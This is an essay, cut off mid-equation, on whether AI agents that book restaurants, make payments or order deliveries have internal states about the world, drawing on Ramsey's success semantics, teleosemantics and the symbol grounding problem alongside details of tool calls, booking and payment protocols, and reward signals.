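# AI agents that act outside the computer, and whether their success gives them reference to the world

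## What is being asked, and the theory of content behind it

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Some agents only write text or edit files, but others send emails, pay invoices, book services or move robots, and whether they succeed depends on facts outside any software. This is relevant to an old problem in the philosophy of mind, which is how a state inside a system can be about something outside it. One answer is success semantics, the theory that a belief's truth condition is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. If that is right, an agent that succeeds or fails in the world may have internal states that are about the world, or its states may be about only the messages that report success.

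A user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday evening. The agent looks at the restaurant's web page and enters an internal state, B, which leads it to book Friday. The booking is a tool call, a structured piece of model output that other software executes as an action. A message then comes back containing the word "confirmed". This is the confirmation signal, the software message from which the agent or its trainer learns that an action succeeded. But the user asked for a table, not a message, and the table will be there only if the restaurant is open on Friday. Having the table there on Friday is the outside outcome, the state beyond the software on which the task's success depends.

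Is B about the restaurant being open on Friday (the restaurant reading), or about the booking software accepting Friday (the software reading)? Most weeks B is true on both readings or false on both, because the software accepts the days on which the restaurant opens. But suppose the owners close one Friday for a family wedding and forget to update the system. The booking goes through, and four people arrive to find the door locked. B was false on the restaurant reading but true on the software reading, which depends only on whether the software accepted Friday.

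### Content, reference and error

Philosophers would call this a question about B's content, which is what B represents as being the case and so what would make it true or false. Reference is the relation between a state or word and the thing in the world it is about. On the restaurant reading, some part of B refers to the restaurant, whereas on the software reading B need only refer to a booking system and a date.

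Whatever has content can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the case of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The target of the person's state is the paper, its content is *cat*, and the mistake is the mismatch between them. So a theory of content for B must do more than identify something that usually accompanies B. It must allow B to occur when its content does not hold, and it must count the right cases as errors. The two readings differ on whether there was any error on the Friday of the wedding.

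The view that B is about whatever causes it can't account for error, as Papineau (1993) explains in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism*. A real ice cream can cause the belief that there is an ice cream in front of you, but so can a plastic one or a hologram. If the belief were about whatever causes it, its content would be "a real ice cream or a plastic one or a hologram", and someone fooled by the plastic one would not be mistaken. Similarly, B can be caused by an open restaurant that posts its hours or by a page that nobody has updated since last year.

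A further difficulty is that B results from a chain of causes. The owners decide to open, someone types the hours into a web page, and the text of the page reaches the model. Philosophers use the term "distal content problem" for the question of why a state is about a distant thing and not a nearer link in the same causal chain. The same problem arises for B's effects, which run through the tool call and the booking software to the table.

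Calling B a belief assumes that the agent has stable internal states that play the role of beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) notes the objection that an AI system's outputs may not reflect such states, and describes the question as largely empirical. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger claim, concluding that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire allow agents built on language models to have both. For the restaurant case, it is enough to assume that the agent has some state that carries over from reading the page to making the booking, and that would have led to a different action under a different goal.

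### The grounding problem

B belongs to a system that learned mostly from text, which raises doubt about whether the system has any content of its own. Harnad raised this doubt about older AI programs, which manipulated symbols by rule. A program might use the symbol "restaurant" without error, yet the symbol might still mean something only to the people reading the output. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how the symbols could acquire meaning that does not depend on human interpreters.

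Language models work with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the worry returns in a new form. They think a system needs referential grounding, which connects a representation to what it represents, and they give two requirements for it. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long and indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information helped. Text can meet the first requirement because the people who wrote it live in the world and their words reflect it. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière point mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Where fine-tuning favours accurate answers, it favours states that carry information about how things are.

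That argument concerns what a model states. An agent also acts, and its training can reward it for the results of its actions, which is a second way to meet the selection requirement. It is a separate question whether meeting the requirement this way is enough for the agent to refer to the restaurant itself.

A system can have states with content, in this sense, without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious, as Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that teleological theories of content are not usually theories of how we grasp meanings or are conscious of them. Critics tend to conflate content with understanding or consciousness. Wolfgang Stegemann, in a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. A defender of success semantics can agree.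 Stegemann's better objection is that the whole approach assumes causes and functions can explain meaning. The only way to justify that assumption is to show that the theory gives sensible answers about particular cases, including awkward ones.

### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

Success semantics goes back to a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey wanted to know how the mental side of a belief, such as words or images in the mind, relates to the things the belief is about. For one simple kind of belief, he gave the example of a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We can say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour is connected with poison because it is useful if,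 and only if, the caterpillars are actually poisonous. In general, any actions that are useful if, and only if, *p* is true might count as a belief that *p*.

"If and only if" means that what the chicken believes must be both sufficient and necessary for its action to be useful. If the caterpillars are poisonous and today is Tuesday, that is sufficient to make avoiding them useful. But it isn't necessary, because avoiding poisonous caterpillars is just as useful on Wednesday, so the day is not part of what the chicken believes.

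Ramsey then set the chicken aside and turned to beliefs that people express in words. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, reads this as a refusal to extend the idea to such beliefs, and would keep it only for the states that immediately guide an action, like the one that steers a hand towards an apple. Such a refusal would be a problem for anyone who wants to apply the idea to language models, which work largely in words. But Ramsey says only that he does not wish to discuss the chicken's kind of belief. A few pages later he asks why he should want to believe something when it is true, if not because the effects of believing it are then more often satisfactory. He still links beliefs in words to success, though he did not build a theory of their content on that link.

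J. T. Whyte proposed in 1990, in a principle Nanay quotes, that a belief's truth condition is what "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the action" that the belief and the desire together cause. To find a belief's truth condition, we pair the belief with a desire, look at the action that results, and ask what would have to be true for the action to fulfil the desire. For example, if the user wants dinner and the agent books a table for Friday, the user gets dinner if the restaurant is open that day, so the truth condition is that the restaurant is open on Friday.

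The word "any" is Whyte's main addition. Suppose the agent also works for a plumber who needs the restaurant's kitchen empty. For this job, B leads it to avoid Friday and choose Monday. The dinner and the repair satisfy different desires, but the same fact about Friday makes each choice a good one. In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, Dokic and Engel (2004) identify the truth condition with whatever stays constant in the world and guarantees success whichever goal the agent pursues. They distinguish this from the result of the action, which changes with the desire.

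The principle applies to types of state, so one lucky success does not make a false belief true. It also applies only to full belief, not to degrees of confidence. An agent that gives the restaurant a 60 per cent chance of being open may reserve a second table elsewhere. The plan then works whether or not the restaurant opens, so we can learn little from its success about what the uncertain state is about. Dokic and Engel reply that a degree of belief must already be a degree of belief in something, namely the condition that would guarantee success if the agent fully believed it.

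### Solving for one belief across many actions

An action usually depends on several beliefs. To book the table, the agent relies on B and also on its beliefs that a table for four is free and that it has the right date. If it has the date wrong, the evening fails even though B is true. So the truth of B alone doesn't guarantee success, even without unforeseen obstacles such as a burst pipe. Adding "provided the agent's other beliefs are true" seems circular, because the principle was supposed to explain truth.

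Papineau answers that we should work out the truth conditions of all the agent's beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations. Nanay sets the method out schematically, and it fits the restaurant easily. Call B "B1", and suppose the agent uses it in three tasks:

- If B1, B2 and B3 are true, A1 succeeds: the party gets its table on Friday.
- If B1, B4 and B5 are true, A2 succeeds: a courier hands a parcel to the restaurant's staff on Friday.
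- If B1, B6 and B7 are true, A3 succeeds: a guest collects a forgotten coat there on Friday.

B2 and B3 concern the free table and the date, B4 and B5 the address and the courier's timetable, and B6 and B7 the coat and the guest's plans. Each of these beliefs also appears in other lines, with other beliefs. A solution gives every belief a truth condition so that all the lines hold at once, and no belief has to have its content beforehand. The content of B1 is then the condition that completes the guarantee in each line where B1 appears. "The restaurant is open on Friday" does this, but "The booking software will accept Friday" does not, because the courier and the guest don't use the booking software. An agent that used B only for bookings would leave us with just the first line, and so with fewer constraints on its content.

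Even in a long list, every line takes for granted what counts as success, which here means that the agent gets what it wants. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) makes the point that without goals there is no success. But desires have content just as beliefs do. Papineau compares the position to a single equation with two unknowns. The principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires constrains the contents of beliefs and desires jointly, but one can reinterpret both together without violating it.

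The booking shows how easily this can happen. If the agent wants a table and B is about the restaurant, the agent gets what it wants when B and its companion beliefs are true. The same is true if the agent wants a confirmed booking and B is about the software. Something besides the principle therefore has to determine what the agent wants. Whyte added a separate account of desire, and Papineau appealed to history.

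### Content from past selection

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, usually understood as what past selection favoured it for. Functions are attractive here because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it cannot do so. Similarly, a state can have the function of occurring when the restaurant is open, yet occur on a Friday when it is closed.

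Papineau starts with desires, and says that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. A belief has no fixed effect, because what it leads to depends on the desire it combines with. Selection therefore favours beliefs indirectly, for helping to cause actions that bring desired results. A belief's truth condition is the condition under which the actions it helps to cause bring those results. This is Whyte's principle, with selection determining the content of desires.

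In Papineau's theory, only a belief's normal purpose, helping to satisfy desires, fixes its content. This restriction matters because false beliefs can be useful in other ways. For example, evolution may have disposed people to believe that they will come through a fight unhurt, since those who believe it do not flinch. The belief prevents flinching whether or not it is true. Papineau treats this as a special purpose, which does not fix content.

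Papineau counts learning within one lifetime as selection, as well as genetic evolution. For example, a pigeon may come to press a bar because pressing it has brought food. So the theory can also apply to trained AI systems. An agent's selection history is the past learning that preserved its states because of what they achieved.

The best-known objection to relying on history is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person, created by accident. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that Swampman's states have the same causal organisation as the person's but, on classical teleosemantics, lack content because they lack the past that fixes it. The paper adds, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that such a system can acquire content once it begins to learn from feedback. Success semantics without a historical requirement avoids the problem, since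 the duplicate's actions would succeed under the same conditions as the original's.

Dokic and Engel take that side. They allow that selection may explain how a creature came to have beliefs and desires, but they deny that it helps determine what the beliefs are about, because the conditions for an action's success are there at the time of the action, whatever happened earlier. For the agent with the booking, the answer could depend on which side is right. Suppose its training rewarded confirmed bookings, and nobody ever checked whether there was a table. Its training then favoured whatever produced the confirmation message, but its users now want real dinners, and whether they get them depends on the restaurant.

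## How a tool call changes something outside the computer

People already use agents to book tables. PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Yelp connected its reservation and waitlist tools to ChatGPT in August 2026. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported that by late November British restaurants were having trouble managing automated requests. What such an agent's state B could be about depends partly on the steps between B and the dinner.

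### From the model to the table

B is a pattern of numbers inside the model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token. B makes the tokens for Friday's date more probable than those for Monday's.

Some of the tokens form a reply to the user and others form a tool call. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two kinds of action: text, which doesn't change the outside world, and structured actions, which fetch information or change something. Both are only tokens when they leave the model. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The software around the model builds its prompts and runs its tool calls. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues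 (2026), calls this software the harness.

In the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the call for the restaurant could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "book_table",
  "input": {
    "restaurant_id": "1234",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "time": "19:30",
    "party_size": 4
  }
}
```

The harness reads the tool's name and inputs and sends a request to a booking service. Google, for example, requires businesses that take bookings through its system to provide a server that can create and update those bookings. The sample request in Google's *Muestras y definiciones de CreateBooking* contains a merchant number, a start time, a party size and the customer's contact details.

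The service then creates a record in a database. Wix's *The Reservation Lifecycle* describes restaurant software in which a record can start as "held", which sets seats aside for ten minutes while the customer finishes the form. It becomes "requested" if the staff have to approve it, and "reserved" once the booking is firm. The record also appears on a screen at the restaurant.

The next steps happen outside the computer. A manager sees a booking for four on Friday at half past seven, puts a sign on table 12, and turns away a couple who walk in at seven. The party arrives and a waiter seats them. The database record can't keep a table free by itself, so these steps depend on people who read it and act on it.

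Each link depends on its own condition. The booking service must accept Friday, someone must look at the screen, and the restaurant must be open when the party arrives. The software reading of B concerns the condition on an early link, while the restaurant reading concerns one that matters near the end. On the Friday of the wedding, the chain worked as far as the restaurant's screen, but nobody was there to look at it.

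### From the booking service back to the model

The booking service usually sends the confirmation signal within seconds, when the dinner may be days away, so the signal can't be an effect of the dinner or of the manager keeping a table free. The signal and the free table usually occur together because they are separate effects of the same booking, but either can occur without the other.

The reply begins with a status code, a number that shows how the server handled the request. The code 200 means "OK", but Google requires the server to return it even if the slot has just become unavailable and no booking was made. The server reports the failure, "SLOT_UNAVAILABLE", in the body of the reply, so a harness that checked only the code would report a booking that didn't exist.

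Even a booking that the service has accepted may not be firm. Besides "confirmed", the statuses in Google's *Definición de BookingStatus* include one for a booking that still awaits the merchant's confirmation, and one for a booking that the merchant has since declined. In the good case, the harness passes something like this to the model:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
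  "content": "CONFIRMED. Booking 890, party of 4, 11 December, 19:30."
}
```

The harness adds this text to the agent's context, the text from which the model produces its next tokens. The addition changes the model's internal states, and the agent outputs a message to the user that the table is booked. The model has no other access to what happened. Anthropic explains that Claude receives a description of the tool and the result that the developer's program returns, but never the code that ran. The result may be empty, because its content is optional.

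An agent can receive confirmation of an action that failed, and it can also receive no confirmation of one that worked. If the network fails after the service has created the booking, the user has a reservation but the agent doesn't get the reply. Google may then send the request again, so it requires the server to recognise the repeat and return the original booking instead of making a second one.

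Some messages record what happened at the restaurant. The update format from Mozrest, which handles restaurant reservation data, has statuses for diners who have been seated, have paid or never came. Booking platforms keep such records on a large scale. EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026) reported that the finance chief of OpenTable's parent company gave that figure for seated covers (diners who took their seats) through ChatGPT at a November earnings call. If a developer passed these records to the agent, its return path would start with what happened in the restaurant.

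But "seated" is still an entry in a database. According to Heartland's *OpenTable User Guide*, which covers connecting a restaurant's till to OpenTable, a table shows as seated when staff open a bill with a table number that exactly matches the reservation's. They must open it between 30 minutes before and 60 minutes after the party sits down. A wrong table number can attach the bill to the wrong reservation. The "paid" status appears when the balance reaches zero, and it remains even if staff later void the payment.

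### From the reply to the weights

In ordinary use, the reply changes only the context, not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If developers use the episode for training, the reply also affects the episode's score, which is used to adjust the weights. Anthropic, for example, has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, which include a web browser and a command line.

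Zhang and colleagues write the score as a reward R(s, a), where s is the state of the world and a is the agent's action. The agent gets a reward for completing the task, smaller rewards for progress, and zero otherwise. By this definition the reward depends on the world, but a program or a person has to work it out from the available information, which for the booking may be only the confirmation signal.

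Suppose a program gives R = 1 if the reply contains "confirmed" and R = 0 otherwise. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of this kind, the change in the weights is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here o is what the agent observed, and π(a | o) is the probability the model gave its action. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that would make that action more probable. The baseline b is often an estimate of the usual score. If b is 0.6, a confirmed booking gives a factor of 0.4, and the model becomes more likely to book in similar circumstances.

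On the Friday of the wedding, the web page, the booking and the reply are the same as on any other Friday, so o, a, R and the change in the weights are the same too. More training of this kind would not help, because the score contains no information about whether the restaurant was open. A score that used the "seated" record would be different on that Friday, but developers could compute it only after the meal. Many developers train agents on simulated tools, which involve no real restaurant.

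### Four kinds of action

How far the reply is from the outcome depends on what the agent is doing. The table compares four kinds of action.

| Action | What success requires | What the agent gets back | When the outcome is known | How often the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The right person receives and reads it | Acceptance by a mail server, in seconds | Minutes to days later, or never | Often, because nothing reports a message left unread or in a spam folder |
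| Electronic payment | The right payee gets the money and keeps it | A receipt marked "success" or "error", usually in seconds | Seconds to months later, depending on the payment system | Rarely once the payment is final, more often while it is pending or open to dispute |
| Booking | The business keeps the place free and the customer can use it | "Confirmed" or "pending", in seconds | At the time of the booking, hours to months later | Sometimes, through overbooking, closures or a late refusal |
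| Physical delivery | The right goods reach the right person | An order number, then shipping updates | Usually days later | Sometimes, through cancelled orders, failed deliveries or returns |

The last column is only a rough ordering. Technical specifications list the ways an order or payment can go wrong but not how often each happens, and the rates must vary a good deal between businesses.

When an agent sends an email, the first response it gets means that a server has accepted the message for delivery. The server may keep trying for several days before it reports a failure, and it won't report one if the address belongs to the wrong person. Acceptance by the server may be almost enough if the user wanted to have an apology on record, but a request for the window table succeeds only if someone at the restaurant reads it and agrees.

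Deliveries produce more records. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* sets out how a shop can sell through ChatGPT. It belongs to a family of standards that Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* attributes to Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. (ChatGPT's own Instant Checkout closed in March 2026, according to the company Eco, but development of the protocol continued.) When the buyer has paid and the shop has created an order, the checkout becomes "completed". The order has its own status, which can be created, in manual review, confirmed, cancelled, shipped or fulfilled. An order can therefore be cancelled after its checkout is completed, and the shop has to send further messages to report this to ChatGPT.

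The Universal Commerce Protocol, or UCP (2026), separates the movement of goods from the movement of money. Shops record shipments in one log, with events such as "delivered", "failed_attempt" and "undeliverable". They record refunds, disputes and cancellations in another, and these can happen at any time, regardless of what has happened to the goods. Shopify's *Order MCP* describes a tool that an agent can use to fetch the current state of an order, for example after an update message has failed to arrive.

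The agent still fetches the shop's record. A human buyer also sees what the shop has recorded, since Google works out a package's status from the event types in the shop's messages, as Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* explains. If the courier scans a parcel as delivered but leaves it at the wrong house, "delivered" appears both on the buyer's page and in the agent's context.

### What a payment system records

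Payments have the most exact records, because the parties may later disagree about who authorised what. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is a specification for payments that agents carry out, and one of its two modes lets an agent pay while the user is away. Suppose the restaurant wants a deposit of $20:

1. The user approves limits on what the agent may spend and whom it may pay. A trusted screen, which may not itself be run by a language model, shows these limits and obtains the user's signature.
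2. The agent puts together the actual purchase and signs it with its own key.
3. The provider of the user's card or account checks the purchase against the limits and releases a payment credential.
4. The restaurant checks that the agent has authority to make this purchase, and asks its payment processor to take the money.
5. The processor accepts or rejects the payment, and the agent gets a signed receipt.

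Ordinary deterministic code does all the checking, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The receipt, in the format of AP2's *Payment Mandate*, contains a status of "Success" or "Error", the issuer, the time, a payment identifier and a code that ties it to the authorisation. A receipt for a successful payment can also include confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network. It has no field for the table. In a dispute, the parties can combine the receipts with the signed authorisations to establish what the user and each company saw, but not what the user got.

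"Success" also doesn't mean that the payment is final. The shop can later refund a card payment, or the buyer's bank can take the money back through a chargeback. Under the protocol behind the ChatGPT checkout, the shop handles both. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells shops to send an update when the status of either changes. An agent that has finished its task by then may never process the update.

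A success message is less likely to be wrong when the payment is made on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Binance's *Payment status* describes a service that submits the payment to the chain and replies with "success" only if the transfer has gone through there. The reply includes the transaction's identifier, which anyone can look up. The message is still separate from the transfer. MPP's *Receipts*, part of a protocol for payments between programs, makes the receipt optional, so a payment can go through without one.

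### Facts that exist because people accept them

The philosopher John Searle's account of institutional facts explains why payments differ from meals. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argues that institutional facts hold only because people collectively accept certain rules, whereas brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, hold whatever anyone thinks. He gives the rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper from the right printing press counts as a banknote, and saying certain words in a ceremony counts as getting married.

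In a bank transfer, the banks lower one balance and raise another, and under the law and the banks' rules this counts as paying. The ledger entries are part of the payment itself, not a report of some further event, such as coins moving between vaults.

The word "partly" is needed for two reasons. First, the context has to be right, since a bank can correct an entry it made by mistake. Second, Searle originally counted electronic records as a form of money, but accepted Barry Smith's objection that they only represent it. On the corrected view, a payment is a change in what people and banks owe each other, which the banks bring about by making the entry. On either view, very little has to happen beyond the entry for the payment to succeed. The receipt the agent reads only reports the entry, and could be forged or out of date.

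Institutional rules can also let a message succeed as soon as it is sent. Under a long-standing rule of English contract law, someone who accepts an offer by post usually has a contract as soon as they post the letter, even if it never arrives. No such rule covers a letter asking for the window table, so that letter fails if it gets lost.

A booking involves both kinds of fact. A restaurant that confirms a booking commits itself to keeping a table, so the confirmation helps create the reservation. The four people at the locked door did have a reservation, which is why they could complain to the restaurant. But no rule makes a confirmation count as a meal. Some users need only the reservation. A traveller who needs proof of a hotel booking for a visa application may never intend to stay there, so the confirmation provides almost all they want.

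A reservation is a commitment between people, and the software only records it. This complicates the choice between the two readings of B, because an agent whose job ended with the confirmation could still have brought about something outside the computer, though only the promise of a table.

Payments are a poor test of whether an agent's states refer to the world, for the same reason that they look like the easiest case: the ledger record and the payment are so closely linked that a state about either one would lead to success in almost the same circumstances. The difference is clearer when the money goes to the wrong recipient. Suppose a fraudster has put a different account number on a restaurant's web page, and the agent sends the deposit there. The ledger entry is correct, the receipt is genuine and a payment has taken place, but the restaurant has received nothing.

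## How success in the world could fix what a state is about

The booking is a better test than a payment, and the argument that B is about the restaurant has four premises and a conclusion:

1. B helps to cause many different actions, depending on what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. What the agent is trying to achieve includes outside outcomes, such as a party having its table on Friday.
3. If the agent's other beliefs are true, the restaurant's being open on Friday is what guarantees that these actions succeed.
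4. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees the success of the actions based on it.
5. So B is true if and only if the restaurant is open on Friday.

The conclusion applies to B as a whole. To refer to the restaurant, B also needs a part that appears in the agent's other beliefs about the restaurant, such as the belief that it has a terrace, and makes the same contribution to each. Otherwise B might work like an alarm bell, which has a condition for ringing correctly but no part that stands for anything.

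Premise 1 is about what happens inside the model, and researchers can test it by experiment. Premise 2 assumes that the agent has goals and that those goals concern things outside the software. Premise 4 is success semantics itself, and its defenders disagree about whether the successes that matter are those the agent would have now or the past successes that shaped it.

### The dispositional version: what would succeed

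Dokic and Engel defend the dispositional version, on which B's truth condition depends on what the agent would do and when those actions would succeed, regardless of B's history. Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, which *AI Wellbeing* discusses, similarly defines a belief by how someone is disposed to act, not by how the disposition arose.

On this view, an agent with real tools gets reference easily. Suppose a developer trains a model on text alone and connects it to a live booking service on Monday morning. From the first tool call, the bookings that state B causes will get people a table only if the restaurant is open, so B is about the restaurant before anyone has eaten there. Even on Sunday, B was arguably already about the restaurant, because the model had no tools but would have booked the right day if given them.

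The trouble is that what a state is about then depends on the model's tools. If the same model were connected to a simulated booking service, with no restaurant behind it, the same pattern of numbers would be about the simulation. On Sunday the model was connected to neither the real service nor the simulated one, and we can't tell from its dispositions alone which connection should count.

It is also unclear whose success matters. Passengers who follow a printed timetable catch their trains only if it is accurate, but nobody thinks the timetable has beliefs, because the passengers want to travel and the passengers act. If an agent merely passes on what its user wants, B might similarly get its content from the user. So the dispositional version needs the agent to have goals of its own.

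### The historical version: what succeeded before

In Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on the past and on whatever uses the state. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* explains the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The call that sends them into the trees is true when there is a leopard, because that is when running into a tree helps a monkey survive. Millikan calls the monkeys that respond the "consumers" of the call, and their behaviour settles what the call means. In the agent, the consumer of B is the later processing that writes the tool call. But the agent has no survival at stake, so something else has to make booking Friday the right response.

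Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a replacement. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that, on Shea's account, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. This can happen through natural selection, learning from feedback, or a behaviour's contribution to an individual's survival. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because these were usually flies. A frog that catches something else has failed, even though it did what frogs always do.

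On this version, real tables must have helped to keep states like B in place. A model whose weights no longer change therefore gains no reference by acting. However many dinners it books, none changes its disposition to book, so none helps to explain why it has that disposition. If the developer trains the next model on records of the dinners, the dinners become part of that model's selection history. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing to what the model's states refer to unless the robot's successes and failures change the model.

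B has no history of its own, since nobody trained the agent on this restaurant's hours for this particular Friday, but it could still have content. A monkey's call can warn of a leopard that none of the monkey's ancestors met, because selection favoured the general practice of calling and running. Training could likewise favour a general method of turning opening hours into bookings, and B would get its content by being a product of that method.

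A stranger consequence of the historical version is that two models with identical weights can differ in what their states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat an untrained model that happens to have a trained model's weights as another Swampman, and deny that its states refer to anything. They then consider a model that learns only to predict text but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that people also trained to be accurate. States that owe their content to the accuracy training in the second model would lack that content in the first, and no experiment on the models alone could detect the difference.

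Defenders of the dispositional version will think this absurd, but history makes that sort of difference elsewhere. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, yet we don't count it as money.

### Memory and learning within a task

Many agents can change their behavior without retraining, because they write notes to a file and read them in later sessions. Suppose the agent receives an angry message about the locked door and writes "phone this restaurant before booking". Over several months it deletes advice that led to wasted evenings and keeps advice that led to dinners. The remaining notes are there because of what happened in restaurants, even though the agent's weights haven't changed.

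Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that something similar can happen within a single run. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, and one theory is that it does this through a kind of optimisation as it processes them. Patel and Pavlick, whom they cite, gave models examples that matched colour words to numerical colour values. Success at this task depends on the colours themselves, so the patterns of activity that this optimisation selects could acquire the function of tracking colours, at least while the examples remain in the context.

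The notes are a less clear case of selection than they seem. The agent deleted its old advice because it read a complaint, and the complaint could have that effect only if the agent already took it to be about this restaurant. So the new note seems to depend on content the model already had, presumably from training. A clearer case would be an agent that tries several ways of booking and keeps the one that works, without being told why it works.

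### Can a model that handles only text refer to anything else?

Language models take in and produce text, so this account might seem not to apply to them. Williams calls this the text-boundedness challenge and illustrates it with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of the people. Its replies may include the signals for "coconut", but it has no way of connecting those signals to coconuts.

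Williams considers a theory on which internal states represent in roughly the way a map does. Relations among the states match relations among things outside, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Matches of this kind are very common and many are accidental, so the theory has two further requirements:

- Causal sensitivity: the system's processing must respond to the relations among its internal states.
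- Success relevance: the system's success must depend on how closely those relations match the ones outside.

As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They asked language models for capital cities and found that certain layers added a particular vector, after which the output changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector when the model was about to output "China", it tended to output "Beijing" instead. Often this only moved the right city up the model's ranking, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. The experiment is still the kind of evidence premise 1 requires, because it shows that a relation between internal states affects what the model does.

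Success relevance is harder to show. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict how people finish a sentence about the capital. B is in the same position on the Friday of the wedding, when it is wrong about the restaurant and right about the software.

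Williams determines a model's task from its training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text, and the feedback depends only on which token came next, so the model would not be penalized for a false continuation that people often write. When human evaluators rate answers for honesty, false answers score badly because they are false, so producing true ones becomes part of the task. Williams concludes that handling only text does not in principle prevent a model from representing the world, but that we need more experiments to know which models do so.

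One such experiment would adjust a model's internal map to fit the real capitals and, separately, to fit the cities that people mention most often with each country. For Australia, the city mentioned most often may well be Sydney rather than Canberra. Whichever adjustment helped the model more would show which match it was using. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this with the locations of cities. When they pushed a model's internal state away from a city's true position, the model became worse at naming the country, but they did not compare this with a map based on word use.

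Researchers could run the same test in the restaurant case. They could shift the agent's state towards the days the restaurant opens, or towards the days the software accepts, and see which change improves its performance. But the first change should produce more dinners and the second more confirmations, so to interpret the result they would first have to know which of these was the agent's task. On Williams's approach, the task depends on how people trained the agent.

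A booking agent also reads and writes only tokens, but the tokens it writes have effects outside the computer. Williams sets such systems aside but mentions one that acts in a web browser as an interesting intermediate case.

### What acting adds to fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar view of fine-tuning, although they rely on states that carry information rather than on maps. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. In their simplest example, judges compare pairs of answers for truthfulness alone, and training makes the preferred answers more probable, which gives the model the ultimate function of answering truthfully.

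Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having states that refer. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having such states.

If they are right, a chatbot with no tools may already refer to restaurants, and acting isn't necessary for reference. But acting can add a check on the people who rate the answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs and not towards the world. The wedding example shows how those beliefs can differ from the world. Suppose a rater checks the answer "open on Friday" against the restaurant's outdated web page and approves it.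 Training then favours agreement with a rater who is wrong. An agent whose score depended on whether the four people got dinner would have lost points for that answer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that facts shape the model through the raters' beliefs, just as a fly affects a frog's eye through light. That seems fair as long as the raters are mostly right and are trying to judge the facts. But a frog also has to swallow what it catches, which gives it a second test that doesn't depend on its eyes. Acting can give an agent a second test too, if the result is used in its training.

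### Do agents have goals?

Premise 2 requires the agent to be trying to achieve something. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system can get goals from a particular kind of learning. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action, which requires a system to learn to produce an output when it is in a certain internal state, partly because that state correlates with something in its environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. But so does AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label photographs and doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its training compared each label with the correct one and went on to the next photograph, so its outputs never affected what it saw next.

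Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, allows for such effects. In Q-learning, one of the methods Butlin discusses, the system estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

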